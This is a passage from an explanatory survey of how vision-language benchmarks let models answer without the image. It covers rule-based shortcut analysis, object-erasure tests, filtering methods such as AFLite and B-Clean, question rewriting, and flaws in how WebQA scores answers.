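3. An algorithm found combinations of words, objects and an answer that recurred in at least about eight examples.
4. They turned each combination into a rule that predicts the answer from the words and objects.
5. They dropped rules that were right less than 30% of the time, and rules with extra conditions that made them less accurate than a simpler rule with the same answer.

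The search produced about 1.12 million rules, many of them near-duplicates. About 90% combined words in the question with objects in the image. One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was correct on 98% of the 667 training examples it matched and 99% of the 291 validation examples. It fails on a question about the sport field in the background of a picture with a racket, where the answer is "soccer".

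Dancette and colleagues combined the more reliable rules and could answer 42.3% of the validation questions, nearly as many as a question-only network. They then divided the questions into an easy set, where at least one rule gives the correct answer, and a set of 63,298 counterexamples, where every rule that applies gives a wrong answer. The counterexamples form a test called VQA-CE. The last two rows of the table show methods that researchers had applied to BUTD in the VQA-CP experiments.

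| Method | All questions | Easy set | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rules | 42.3% | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Question-only network | 44.1% | 58.6% | 11.6% |
| BUTD | 63.5% | 76.7% | 33.9% |
| BLOCK | 63.9% | 77.7% | 32.9% |
| ViLBERT | 67.8% | 80.5% | 39.2% |
| BUTD with Learned-Mixin+H | 61.2% | 73.1% | 34.3% |
| BUTD with random-image penalty | 63.3% | 76.2% | 34.4% |

The three image models in the middle rows scored 29 to 31 points lower on the counterexamples than overall. Using the rules explains only part of this drop. "Yes" and "no" are less common among the counterexamples, so guessing is harder, and unusual scenes may be harder to recognise. Comparing similar models is more useful. BLOCK scored slightly higher than BUTD overall but 1 point lower on the counterexamples, so its advantage came entirely from questions that a simple rule can answer.

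Learned-Mixin+H and the random-image penalty raised BUTD's score by more than 12 points on VQA-CP, but by half a point or less on the counterexamples. This supports Teney and colleagues' explanation that such methods gained mainly from the reversed answers in VQA-CP. The combined rules also scored 22.6% on VQA-CP, against 16.0% for the question-only network, so shifting the common answers still left some combinations of words and objects that could be used to predict the answer.

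To examine model behavior more directly, Dancette and colleagues looked for rules that always predicted a model's answers, including the wrong ones. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. The rule applied to 31 validation examples and gave the wrong answer for 4 of them. BUTD and ViLBERT answered "skateboarding" all 31 times. The question-only network never did, so a test without images would not have found this pattern. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because when so many rules are searched, some would match a model's answers on a few dozen examples by chance.

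### Erasing the object in question

These rules use the image, but only to recognise one or two objects. More recently, *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model even needs to see the object that the question is about. It used seven open models and POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether a particular object is in a photograph. The models scored 50–57% without the image, which is about chance for balanced yes/no questions, and 94–98% with it, so the vision-blind gap is close to its maximum.

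Lan and colleagues then took the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and edited the photographs. In one version they painted the object black along its outline, in another they covered it with a black box, and in a third they used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often each model still answered that the object was there.

| Model | Original | Black outline | Black box | Replaced |
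|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% | – |

With the object painted black, every model answered "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. A person might sometimes do the same, because a black shape on a baseball player's hand still looks like a glove. Even with the box, which also hides the outline, five of the seven models answered "yes" more than half the time. They probably inferred the object from its surroundings. A baseball field makes "yes" a likely answer to "Is there a baseball glove in the image?", even though the question alone doesn't reveal the answer.

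These models must use more than the surroundings. Their accuracy on the unedited photographs means they correctly answered "no" to most questions about absent objects, and the share of "yes" answers fell further when another object replaced the original. A large black patch may also be a cue that something is hidden there. The effect also varies between benchmarks. On MME, a broader test, covering the object with a box reduced the share of "yes" answers to between 20% and 45%.

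The editing also weakened the models' preference for "yes", often without changing the answer. Lan and colleagues measured this preference as

log P("yes") − log P("no")

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 for the original photograph and 0.60 after an object is erased from it, its answer is the same both times, so accuracy doesn't reflect the drop. The drop still suggests that the model was using the object to some extent.

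## Removing or rewriting questions that need no image

Benchmark builders can remove questions that a model answers correctly without the image. This can also remove good questions, because a model guessing at random on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. Filters differ mainly in how well they separate lucky guesses from real shortcuts, and in whether the models used for filtering are also the ones being tested.

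### AFLite

*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, an algorithm that removes predictable items from a dataset without anyone having to say what makes them predictable. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, gave it a theoretical basis and tested it more widely. It works as follows:

1. Train a large model on a small part of the data, then use it to turn every other item into a list of numbers. Discard the part used for training.
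2. Divide the other items at random into two parts. Train a simple classifier on one part and have it predict the answers in the other.
3. Do this many times with new random divisions.
4. Score each item by how often the classifiers predicted its answer correctly when they had not trained on it.
5. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number and only above a set threshold.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until few items pass the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

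If 20 classifiers predict the colour of a fire engine without having trained on that question, and 19 of them are right, the question's score is 0.95.

The repetition matters because removing some items changes which of the others are predictable. Suppose a set has 100 counting questions, and the classifiers have learned only which answer is most common.

| Correct answer | Original | Remove 40 at once | Remove 10 at a time, four times |
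|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Majority baseline | 50% | 50% | 33% |

If the filter removes 40 questions at once, all of them have the answer "2", so "3" becomes the best guess and is right just as often as "2" was. If the filter rescores the remaining questions after every 10 removals, it stops removing "2"s once "2" is no longer the most common answer.

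Le Bras and colleagues ran AFLite on SNLI, a sentence-pair dataset in which a model can often predict the label from one sentence alone. The language model RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original data and 62.6% after filtering. It still scored 88.3% with a random subset of the same size, so the smaller amount of data explains little of the drop. Filtering only once, with a single model, lowered the score to 72.1%.

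People's accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. AFLite's classifiers had both sentences, so they could predict an item because of a shortcut or because it was simply easy, and the algorithm removes both kinds. In visual question answering, a builder can partly avoid this problem by withholding the image from the filter, so that questions that are easy only with the image stay in the set.

### Filtering with text-only models

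*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) presents MMStar, a benchmark selected from 22,401 questions in six other benchmarks. Eight language models tried to answer each question without its image, and only questions that at most two models answered correctly were kept. From the remaining 11,607, three experts chose 1,500 that needed the image and covered a range of skills and difficulty.

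Keeping questions that up to two of the eight models answer correctly protects some of them from being removed because of lucky guesses. If all eight models guessed independently, this rule would still remove 32% of four-option questions, but a rule that allowed no correct answers would remove 90%. Lucky guesses can't explain the worst cases, though. In ScienceQA, a school science benchmark, 57.2% of questions were answered correctly by at least six of the eight models, while independent guessing would produce that result on only 0.4% of four-option questions.

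The builders then tested 22 language models on MMStar without images. Eight of these had served as the filter, so their low scores partly result from the selection. One of the eight, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 12.2%, below the 24.6% for random choice, although refusals to answer also lowered its score. The other 14 models are better evidence, though most were smaller than the filter models and many came from the same families. The best of these 14 scored 26.4%.

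For MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues gave four open language models ten attempts at each MMMU question and told them to answer even if the image seemed necessary. They dropped a question if at least three of the models answered it correctly more than five times. Llama 3 70B could answer a question about which group most strongly supported the Grange, an organisation represented by a figure in a cartoon. The model identified the Grange as a farmers' movement and picked "Western farmers".

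Ten attempts almost eliminate luck if a model makes a new random guess each time, since it would be right more than five times on only 2% of four-option questions. Repeated attempts help less if the model guesses the same option every time it sees a question. Four models that each repeat their guesses, but guess independently of one another, would still remove about 5% of the questions by chance.

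Yue and colleagues drew 60 questions in each of 30 subjects from those that passed. Experts removed 70 of these while adding the extra answer options, which left 1,730.

Filters of this kind become less effective as models improve. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, tested VideoMME, a benchmark that its builders had filtered with a leading model of the time. Without the videos, GPT-4o answered 47.0% of the questions correctly and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.2%, where chance is 25%. On VideoMMMU, a benchmark of educational videos, the two models scored 38.6% and 61.1%. Newer models can recall more facts, and their training data may also include the published questions.

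### Iterative Bias Pruning and VSI-Bench-Debiased

To remove patterns peculiar to a benchmark, such as VSI-Bench's many answers of "2", Brown and colleagues adapted AFLite to use the scores from their Test-set Stress-Test. They call the result Iterative Bias Pruning. The builder chooses how many questions to remove in total, how many to remove at a time, and a threshold below which a score is acceptable. The procedure is then:

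1. Score every question with a blind model that trained on other questions from the test set.
2. Stop if no score is above the threshold.
3. Remove the batch of questions with the highest scores.
4. Score the remaining questions again, and continue until the total is reached.

As a control, Brown and colleagues removed the same number of questions at random. A useful filter should widen the gap between vision and blind models more than random removal does.

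They also built a pruned benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, without this algorithm. They wrote a filter by hand for each question type, using statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. The table shows the gap for LLaVA-Video-7B after its extra training on questions made from VSI-Bench's templates.

| Method | Questions removed | Gap | Gap after random removal |
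|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0% | 12.4 | – |
| Iterative pruning, ranked within each answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Iterative pruning, equal share of each question type | 54.0% | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| Iterative pruning, same number of each type as the hand-written filters | 54.0% | 14.5 and 14.7 (two runs) | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 54.0% | 16.7 | 12.4 |

The algorithm worked only when it ranked questions within each type and removed more than half of them, and even then the hand-written filters did better.

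On VSI-Bench-Debiased, the model's score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. These averages imply that on the questions Brown and colleagues removed, the model had scored about 55.5 without the video and 64.3 with it, so the video still added almost 9 points on those questions.

The gap is wider on the pruned benchmark partly because the blind score is lower there (32.0, compared with 44.7 on the original), which leaves more points to gain. Adding the video recovered 22% of the points missing from the blind score on the original benchmark (12.4 of 55.3) and 25% on the pruned one (16.7 of 68.0).

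The low blind score also depends on what this model had learned. If a filter removes objects of typical size, a model that guesses typical sizes will do badly, much as a model that answers "red" does badly on a shifted test. Another model could learn the patterns that remain in the pruned set, but these are unknown because Brown and colleagues did not repeat their stress test on it.

The effect varied between models. The gap grew from 19.2 to 26.0 for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, but shrank from 9.0 to 8.5 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The two models with the highest original blind scores had the largest increases, as expected if they had relied most on the removed patterns. The pruning also changed what the benchmark covers. It removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues released the pruned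 version as a separate test rather than a replacement.

On MMMU, pruning had no clear effect. Brown and colleagues removed the 100 questions on which the blind model gained most from training on other MMMU questions. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap rose from 6.7 to 7.5, within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 from 1,000 random removals. This fits their earlier finding that MMMU has few patterns to learn. But the same model's gap hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either, so it may be a poor model for detecting the effect.

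### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter method, B-Clean, for comparing a given group of models on an existing benchmark. Every model first answers the whole benchmark without images. The tester then removes each question that any model answered correctly, and runs all the models on the remaining questions with the images. An optional step also removes questions that a text-only model can answer after training on the discarded ones.

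Asadi and colleagues applied B-Clean to three benchmarks, without the optional step. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after.

| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions kept | 240 of 1,042 | 514 of 2,000 | 428 of 1,730 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 76.0% → 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% → 22.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% → 23.2% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

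About a quarter of each benchmark remained. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, but the new order depends on a difference of about 10 questions on the first and 5 on the second. GPT-5.1's 8-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro disappeared, which is a firmer result than the new order.

Because one correct answer is enough to remove a question, luck has a large effect. If n models guess independently among k options, the share of questions removed is:

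share removed by luck = 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ

Three guessers would remove 49% of five-option questions and 58% of four-option ones, even if the text contained no clue at all. Ten guessers would remove 89% and 94%. (MMMU-Pro's standard questions have up to ten options, for which three guessers would remove 27%, but Asadi and colleagues describe the version they used as having four.)

B-Clean removed 77% of MicroVQA's questions, which have five options each. Suppose at least one of the three models could answer some of the questions from the text alone, and all three guessed independently on the rest. About 55% of the questions, or 574, would then have been answerable from the text. Lucky guesses would have removed 228 of the other 468, almost as many as the 240 that remained. They would have removed fewer if the models sometimes declined to answer.

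A tester could reduce this loss by removing a question only when at least two of the three models answer it correctly, which lowers the share removed by luck from 49% to 10%. Repeating each question with its options in a different order, as Kołos and colleagues do, would also help.

### Why the cleaned MicroVQA scores are near chance

With the images, the three models scored between 15% and 23% on the cleaned MicroVQA. Random guessing on 240 five-option questions scores between 15% and 25% about 95% of the time. These results aren't enough to conclude that the models can't use microscope images at all.

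A model that ignores the images can score below 20% on the cleaned set, because the set contains only questions that every model got wrong without the images. One of these models would score 0% if it repeated its earlier answers and 20% if it made new random guesses.

With the images, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the original questions correctly. B-Clean kept only 37 of these and removed the other 604. Without images, GPT-5.1 had answered 456 questions correctly, so it got at least 148 of the removed questions right only with the images. B-Clean removed those because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without images. The same calculation for all three models gives the following minimums.

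| Model | Correct with images, where it had failed blind but another model had not | Correct with images, where all three had failed blind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | at least 148 of 346 (43%) | 37 of 240 (15%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | at least 141 of 334 (42%) | 53 of 240 (22%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | at least 326 of 467 (70%) | 56 of 240 (23%) |

Each model had failed all the questions in its row without the images. The models did two to three times as well or better on the questions that B-Clean threw away as on those it kept. If the cleaned set were a fair sample of questions that need the image, the two percentages in a row should be similar.

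One explanation is that the cleaned set is unusually hard. Some of its questions may have misleading wording, depend on details that no model can make out, or have a wrong answer key. Suppose 5% of the original questions have a wrong key, and a blind model picks the keyed answer to these only by luck. About half of them would remain after filtering, compared with 23% of all questions, so questions with wrong keys would make up 11% of the cleaned set.

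The images may also have helped less than the middle column suggests. A model that declines to answer when the image is missing may answer from general knowledge when given any image. A tester could check this by attaching images from unrelated questions. If Gemini 3 Pro still got most of the 467 questions right, it would be answering them from the text.

On the cleaned version of MMMU-Pro, the models score 67% to 73%. This is too far above chance to be explained by luck and selection, so there is little doubt that the models use the images there. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating cleaned scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of a model that wasn't used in the cleaning.

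### Does filtering distort comparisons?

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to using one model as a filter and building a benchmark from the examples it gets wrong. They argue that such a benchmark rewards models for differing from the filter model even if they are no better, and that it can stop testing whole skills the filter model has already mastered.

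The distortion can be large. In an invented example, Model A answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the builder keeps the 200 it fails.

| Model | All 1,000 questions | The 200 that A fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B, whose errors are unrelated to A's | 80% | 80% |
| C, which makes three-quarters of A's errors and no others | 85% | 25% |

C is the best model on the full set, but B appears far better on the filtered set. The filtered score still includes C's new successes but leaves out most of B's new errors, because the builder removed those questions.

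Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this with real models by using AFLite to filter four language datasets, with each of 18 models in turn supplying the features. On one of the datasets, MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking depended on which one was used for filtering, and almost every model fell several places when the filter used its own base model.

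Some of this instability is noise, because a few questions can change a model's rank when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. On the two commonsense datasets, where filtering lowered scores less, the stronger models still tended to rank higher.

Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filter models left more items on which the human annotators disagreed. These items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Comparisons between models then depend heavily on the items with the least certain answers. This dependence may also be part of the problem with the cleaned MicroVQA.

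The objection is weaker when the filter receives only text, because it then removes questions that a model can answer without the image and keeps those it can answer only with the image. B-Clean also treats the models under test more evenly than filtering with a single model does, because it removes every question that any of them answers correctly without the image. A model added later has an advantage, since questions that only it can answer without the image are still in the set.

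Builders can limit the distortion in several ways. Le Bras and colleagues and Brown and colleagues used a random-removal control, which shows whether scores changed because of which questions the filter removed or just how many. It doesn't show whether the filter treats all models equally. To address that, a builder can use models outside the comparison to choose the questions. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several different models, which should reduce the penalty for any one of them but wouldn't stop the filter from favouring disputed items.

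Researchers can also check the result with a model that took no part in the filtering. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to select 181,710 training questions that it couldn't answer from the text, and found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B couldn't answer 85% of them either. Random guessing on four-option questions would fail 75% of the time, so the 85% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the questions need an image.

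Reporting scores on both the full and the filtered set is probably the most useful precaution. In the invented example, it would show that B leads C only on the questions A got wrong. It would also show when filtering makes little difference, as with the 18 benchmarks Yuan and colleagues filtered, where the models' ranking hardly changed.

### Rewriting the question instead

Removing questions wastes work when each one takes a long time to write. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025), in *MicroVQA*, report that biologists took 30 to 40 minutes to write each question, so the 802 questions that B-Clean removed represent at least 400 hours of work. A builder can often keep the picture and the subject and change only the wording. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* gives the example "What is the capital of Nebraska?", which can be answered without a map. The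 question would need the map if it asked for the capital of the highlighted area instead.

Burgess and colleagues had to rewrite their questions before releasing them. They first had a language model convert the biologists' long questions and answers to multiple choice, but GPT-4o scored 93% on the result without the images. General biology knowledge was enough to rule out many of the wrong options, and others were too vague compared with the correct one. The team improved the language model's instructions and built RefineBot, a system of language models that revises questions to remove these shortcuts. The best model they tested on the final version, with images, scored 53%. Rewritten questions can still become outdated, as filtered ones can, and GPT-5.1 later answered 44% of them correctly without the images.

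Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SurgCheck*, kept both the original and the rewritten questions, so that they could measure what the wording contributes. Their benchmark uses 1,933 frames from videos of gallbladder operations. An original question might ask what action "the bipolar" is performing. A bipolar is an instrument that seals tissue with an electric current, so its name suggests the answer. The rewritten question says "the tool" and identifies it in one of four ways:

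- a red box drawn on the image
- a red arrow
- its position in the image
- a description, such as the tool in the operator's right hand

The image and the correct answer stay the same. Questions that name nothing, such as how many instruments are visible, need no second version.

Three of four models that had not been trained on the benchmark scored 0.4 to 3.4 points lower on the rewritten questions than on the originals, and the fourth scored 1.2 points higher. Shin and colleagues then trained five models on the original questions. All five scored lower on the rewritten test questions than on the original ones, by 3.7 to 8.0 points. Two of these models were designed for surgery, and each lost about 7 points.

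The effect is much larger for some types of question than it is overall. The table shows how the trained LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 scored on questions about what an instrument is doing and what it is acting on.

| Question type | Original, with image | Original, without image | Rewritten, with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 79.4 | 72.6 | 29.7 |
| Target | 52.6 | 47.8 | 36.9 |

Adding the image raised the model's score by only about 7 points on the original action questions and 5 on the target questions, which is strong evidence that the model could largely infer the answers from the instrument's name. By contrast, on questions that ask for a structure by its position relative to another, the model scored 20.3 on the rewritten versions with the image and 11.1 on the originals without it.

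The drop from 79.4 to 29.7 is harder to interpret. The rewritten questions remove the shortcut, but they also require the model to find and recognise the tool. The model had also trained only on the original wording, so "the tool" and the red marks were unfamiliar. Scores fell most with the box and the arrow, which show exactly where to look, and least with the descriptions. This would be surprising if the missing name were the only difficulty, but less so if the models had not learned to use the marks.

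Training a second copy of each model on both kinds of wording would separate the effect of losing the shortcut from the effect of an unfamiliar format. Shin and colleagues could also test the models on the rewritten questions without images. A high score would mean that the models can still guess answers from the new wording, perhaps because surgeons tend to hold certain tools in certain hands.

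## How the measures hold up on image questions and on text questions

WebQA allows a direct comparison of image questions and text questions because the same systems answered both. The two main systems Chang and colleagues tested in 2021 were VLP, a network they had fine-tuned on WebQA, and PICa, which relies on the language model GPT-3. GPT-3 can't process pictures, so PICa gave it each image's description, plus a caption and a list of tags from another model. PICa also gave it up to eight solved examples from the training set.

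The table shows accuracy without any sources, then with the gold sources. The systems received the gold sources directly, so choosing the wrong ones couldn't lower their scores. Human scores come from comparing annotators' answers with one another.

| Questions | Number in test | VLP | PICa | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 935 | 16.1% → 17.2% | 26.7% → 27.4% | 100% |
| Choice between named things | 981 | 49.0% → 52.9% | 70.1% → 70.1% | 96.8% |
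| Colour | 228 | 3.9% → 2.8% | 30.8% → 42.5% | 95.8% |
| Shape | 62 | 0.8% → 0.0% | 19.0% → 17.3% | 94.8% |
| Number | 200 | 0.5% → 0.5% | 14.2% → 13.8% | 95.0% |
| Other image questions | 1,058 | 27.9% → 28.6% | 45.3% → 48.7% | 87.8% |
| All image questions (weighted average) | 3,464 | 27.0% → 28.6% | 44.1% → 46.0% | 94.7% |
| Text questions | 4,067 | 18.1% → 50.4% | 42.8% → 74.8% | 94.0% |

The gold sources added about 32 points to each system's accuracy on text questions, but less than 2 points on image questions overall. The only large gain in an image category was PICa's, of almost 12 points on colour.

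### Did the shifted split cause the low image scores?

Chang and colleagues suggest that the models may have ignored the images. They also point to their test set, which they designed so that patterns learned from the training questions would not help on the image questions.

The design probably kept guessing scores down. Without sources, VLP got only 0.5% on number questions, as expected if it kept giving numbers that were common in training but rare in the test. But it also got 0.5% with the gold images. A model that could count the objects in a picture should have gained most on these questions, because its guesses were nearly always wrong. The split may still have indirectly lowered the score with images, because a model that can do well in training by giving common answers may never learn to use them.

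WebQA's builders split the image questions in the "other" category at random, as they did the text questions, and the benchmark scores both groups by the same rule. VLP still gained only 0.7 points from the gold images, compared with 32.3 from the gold passages. Neither the split nor the scoring rule can explain that difference, so VLP probably made poor use of the images.

PICa's results fit this explanation. GPT-3 had no training on WebQA beyond the examples in its prompt, so the shifted answers should have affected it less. The sources still added little except on colour. Captions and tags often include colour, but they are less likely to include the exact number of windows in a building. Chang and colleagues also attribute PICa's low image scores to this loss of detail.

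Image models of that period could answer some questions from pictures, though. *MuRAG* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) lists results for MultimodalQA's image questions, on which a question-only model gave the exact answer 11.0% of the time and a system with a separate image model 37.8%. Those questions were probably easier to answer from a picture than WebQA's, because many concerned posters and logos, and the image model chose from a fixed list of answers. Retraining VLP on a random split of WebQA's colour, shape and number questions would have shown how much the shift itself mattered.

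### How WebQA scores a sentence

A WebQA answer is a full sentence, which the scorer compares with a short list of correct keywords. For colour, shape, number and yes/no questions, the scorer picks out the words in the sentence that belong to that category, such as all the colours, and computes their F1 against the keywords. For all other questions, including choice and text questions, it uses recall, the share of the correct keywords that appear in the sentence.

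Recall doesn't penalise extra words, which matters for choice questions. Suppose the question is "Which has a dome, Aldby Library or Corwen Library?" and the correct keywords are "Aldby Library". If the scorer counts each word separately, it gives these results:

| Answer | Recall |
|---|---|
| Aldby Library has a dome. | 100% |
| Corwen Library has a dome. | 50% |
| Aldby Library and Corwen Library both have domes. | 100% |
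| Corwen Library has a dome, but Aldby Library does not. | 100% |

The last answer gets full marks even though it states the opposite of the truth. A system that named one library at random would average 75%, so PICa's 70.1% on choice questions, with and without sources, could come largely from guessing. Chang and colleagues acknowledge the problem with choice questions, noting that a correct comparison may need to mention both things, and leave a better measure to future research.

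WebQA uses F1 for yes/no questions so that a model can't gain by saying both words, but the penalty is too small. A sentence containing both "yes" and "no" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 67%. Answering "yes and no" to every question would therefore score higher than a coin toss (50%) or VLP (17.2%). WebQA's main score multiplies accuracy by fluency, so the odd wording would lower the main score somewhat, but it wouldn't affect the results in the accuracy table.

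The choice of measure can reverse whether image questions or text questions look harder. *One Token per Multimodal Evidence* (Zheng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores for the same answers on WebQA's validation set. LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older vision-language model, generated the answers with five sources found by the Nemo retriever.

| Measure | Image questions | Text questions |
|---|---|---|
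| F1 against the reference answer | 53.0 | 48.6 |
| WebQA's keyword accuracy | 37.2 | 57.9 |

Chang and colleagues warned that F1 over a whole sentence gives credit for copying the question even when the colour or count is wrong. For example, if the roof of the Lisbon ferry terminal is red, the answer "The roof of the Lisbon ferry terminal is green" still shares nearly all its words with the correct one.

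### Later systems

Accuracy on WebQA's test set has risen a great deal since 2021. VLP scored 36.7% with sources it selected itself, and MuRAG, a model that retrieves images and text before answering, reached 54.6% in 2022. *MMRAG-RFT* reported 76.3% in December 2025 and presents this as the highest result, but *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models* had already reported 77% for GPT-4o, which selected its own sources and was not trained on WebQA.

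People scored 94.3% on accuracy, so these systems were still well behind. But *MMRAG-RFT*'s combined score of 58.3 is higher than the 52.4 that Chang and colleagues report for people. Its higher fluency score, 70.8 compared with 55.1 for people, makes up for its lower accuracy. WebQA measures fluency by comparing a sentence with reference answers, and a trained system can learn their style. The combined score is therefore a poor basis for claiming human-level performance.

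*MMRAG-RFT* also trained a system on a small selection of WebQA's questions. It discarded questions that a trained model answered incorrectly, to remove labelling errors, and then balanced the categories. The system trained on the remaining 5,000 questions reached 71.1% on the test set. This filtering is the reverse of AFLite's, which removes questions whose answers models can predict. Discarding the questions a model gets wrong may remove wrong labels, but it probably also removes exceptions to the shortcuts that the model had learned.

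Scores for the whole test set don't show whether the gap between image and text questions has closed. Chen and colleagues checked 200 of MuRAG's answers by hand and judged 80% correct on text questions but only 64% on image questions. Miscounting caused about half the image errors, and failing to recognise an object caused another 29%. Mistakes about colour and shape were much rarer. These results suggest that by 2022 a model could make some use of WebQA's pictures, and that counting was its main weakness.

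The size and even the direction of the gap depend on the system. Zheng and colleagues compared the Nemo retriever with their own method, Latent Memory, which compresses each image or passage into a single vector. In the table, "recall" is the percentage of gold sources that appear among the five retrieved.

| Sources given to LLaVA-1.5-13B | Image recall | Image accuracy | Text recall | Text accuracy |
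|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five from Nemo | 81.4% | 37.2% | 87.1% | 57.9% |
| Five from Latent Memory | 91.2% | 44.2% | 70.5% | 34.3% |
| All the candidates | – | 0.0% | – | 10.0% |

With Latent Memory, image questions look easier than text questions, although the same model writes the answers to both. Retrieval is part of the reason, and a single vector may also lose details of a passage that are needed to answer the question. In the last row, all the candidates together were too long for LLaVA-1.5, which often produced blanks or nonsense, so its score of zero doesn't measure how hard the image questions are.

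Results also vary with the kind of image question. *Quantifying Memorization* used length and vocabulary to measure how hard WebQA's image questions were to read. GPT-4o found the right sources more often for the more complex questions but answered them less accurately. The extra wording probably helps identify the source but also makes the question harder to answer. *CrossModalQA* (2026) reports that finding the right text matters more for questions that use a picture to identify something and then ask for a fact about it, while finding the right image matters more for questions whose answer is in the picture.

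### Does a right answer from a random image show memorisation?

A model that can answer image questions correctly with irrelevant images must be getting its answers elsewhere. Carragher and colleagues measure this with the Parametric Proxy Rate (PPR):

PPR = accuracy with random distractors / accuracy with gold sources

A PPR of 100% would mean the gold sources made no difference. The table covers image questions from the validation set, and the accuracy with gold sources is calculated from the other two columns.

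| Model | Accuracy with random distractors | Accuracy with gold sources | PPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 54% | 32% |
| Qwen2 | 26% | 49% | 53% |
| Qwen2 trained on WebQA | 45% | 58% | 77% |
| MH-VoLTA, trained on WebQA | 60% | 73% | 82% |

Training on WebQA raised Qwen2's accuracy by 19 points when the model was given random distractors, but by only about 9 points when it was given the gold sources. Much of what it learned therefore improved its answers even without the right picture.

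Carragher and colleagues treat a high PPR as a sign that a model relies on memorised information. But a model can also do well with random images by learning which answers are common, especially as 62% of the questions are yes/no. If MH-VoLTA got 70% of the yes/no questions and 43% of the others right by giving likely answers, it would score 60% without knowing anything about the buildings or animals. The builders shifted the answers only in the test set, so answers that were common in training were probably common in validation too.

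A low PPR is also hard to interpret. A model that guessed at random on the yes/no questions and got everything else wrong would score 31%, but GPT-4o scored only 17% with random distractors. It may have declined to answer many questions, or answered "no" because the wrong picture didn't show what the question asked about. If it had scored 31%, its PPR would have been 57%, about the same as untrained Qwen2's. GPT-4o's low PPR is therefore partly a sign that it didn't guess, which is usually desirable but is different from having memorised less.

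Chen and colleagues give an example of the same ambiguity. When asked whether an angel in front of Berlin's cathedral is holding a dead or a living boy, MuRAG retrieved the wrong image but still correctly answered "dead". They suspect it used clues in the text, but the question names only two possible answers, so a guess would be right half the time.

The test results are some evidence that Qwen2 learned more from training than which answers are common. With sources from the retriever UniVL-DR, it scored 52% on the test set before training and 70% after. But the builders deliberately shifted the common answers only for questions about colour, shape and number, which make up 490 of the roughly 7,500 test questions. Training may also have taught Qwen2 to phrase its answers the way the scorer expects.

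Calculating the PPR separately for each category would help test whether answer priors are the main cause. If they are, the rate should be high for yes/no questions and much lower for colours and numbers. Training a question-only model on the same data would show how well the priors alone predict the answers. A tester could then check whether memorised facts explain some of what remains, for instance by seeing whether a model does better on famous buildings than on obscure ones.

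### Text questions that need only one passage

WebQA's text questions have a different weakness. Almost all of them have at least two gold passages, but a model can sometimes answer from just one. For example, one question asks how doctors diagnose a condition "also known as reversible posterior leukoencephalopathy syndrome". One gold passage explains that this is another name for PRES, and the other says that a brain scan usually provides the diagnosis. If no other candidate passage mentions a diagnosis, a model can answer "by brain scan" from the second passage alone, without connecting the two names.

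*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions meant to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. Their model, which doesn't combine paragraphs, reached an F1 of 67, comparable to the best models that do. People correctly answered more than 80% of the questions without seeing all the necessary paragraphs. Min and colleagues give two reasons. A question may ask for a kind of thing that only one paragraph mentions, or it may include more facts than are needed to identify the answer.

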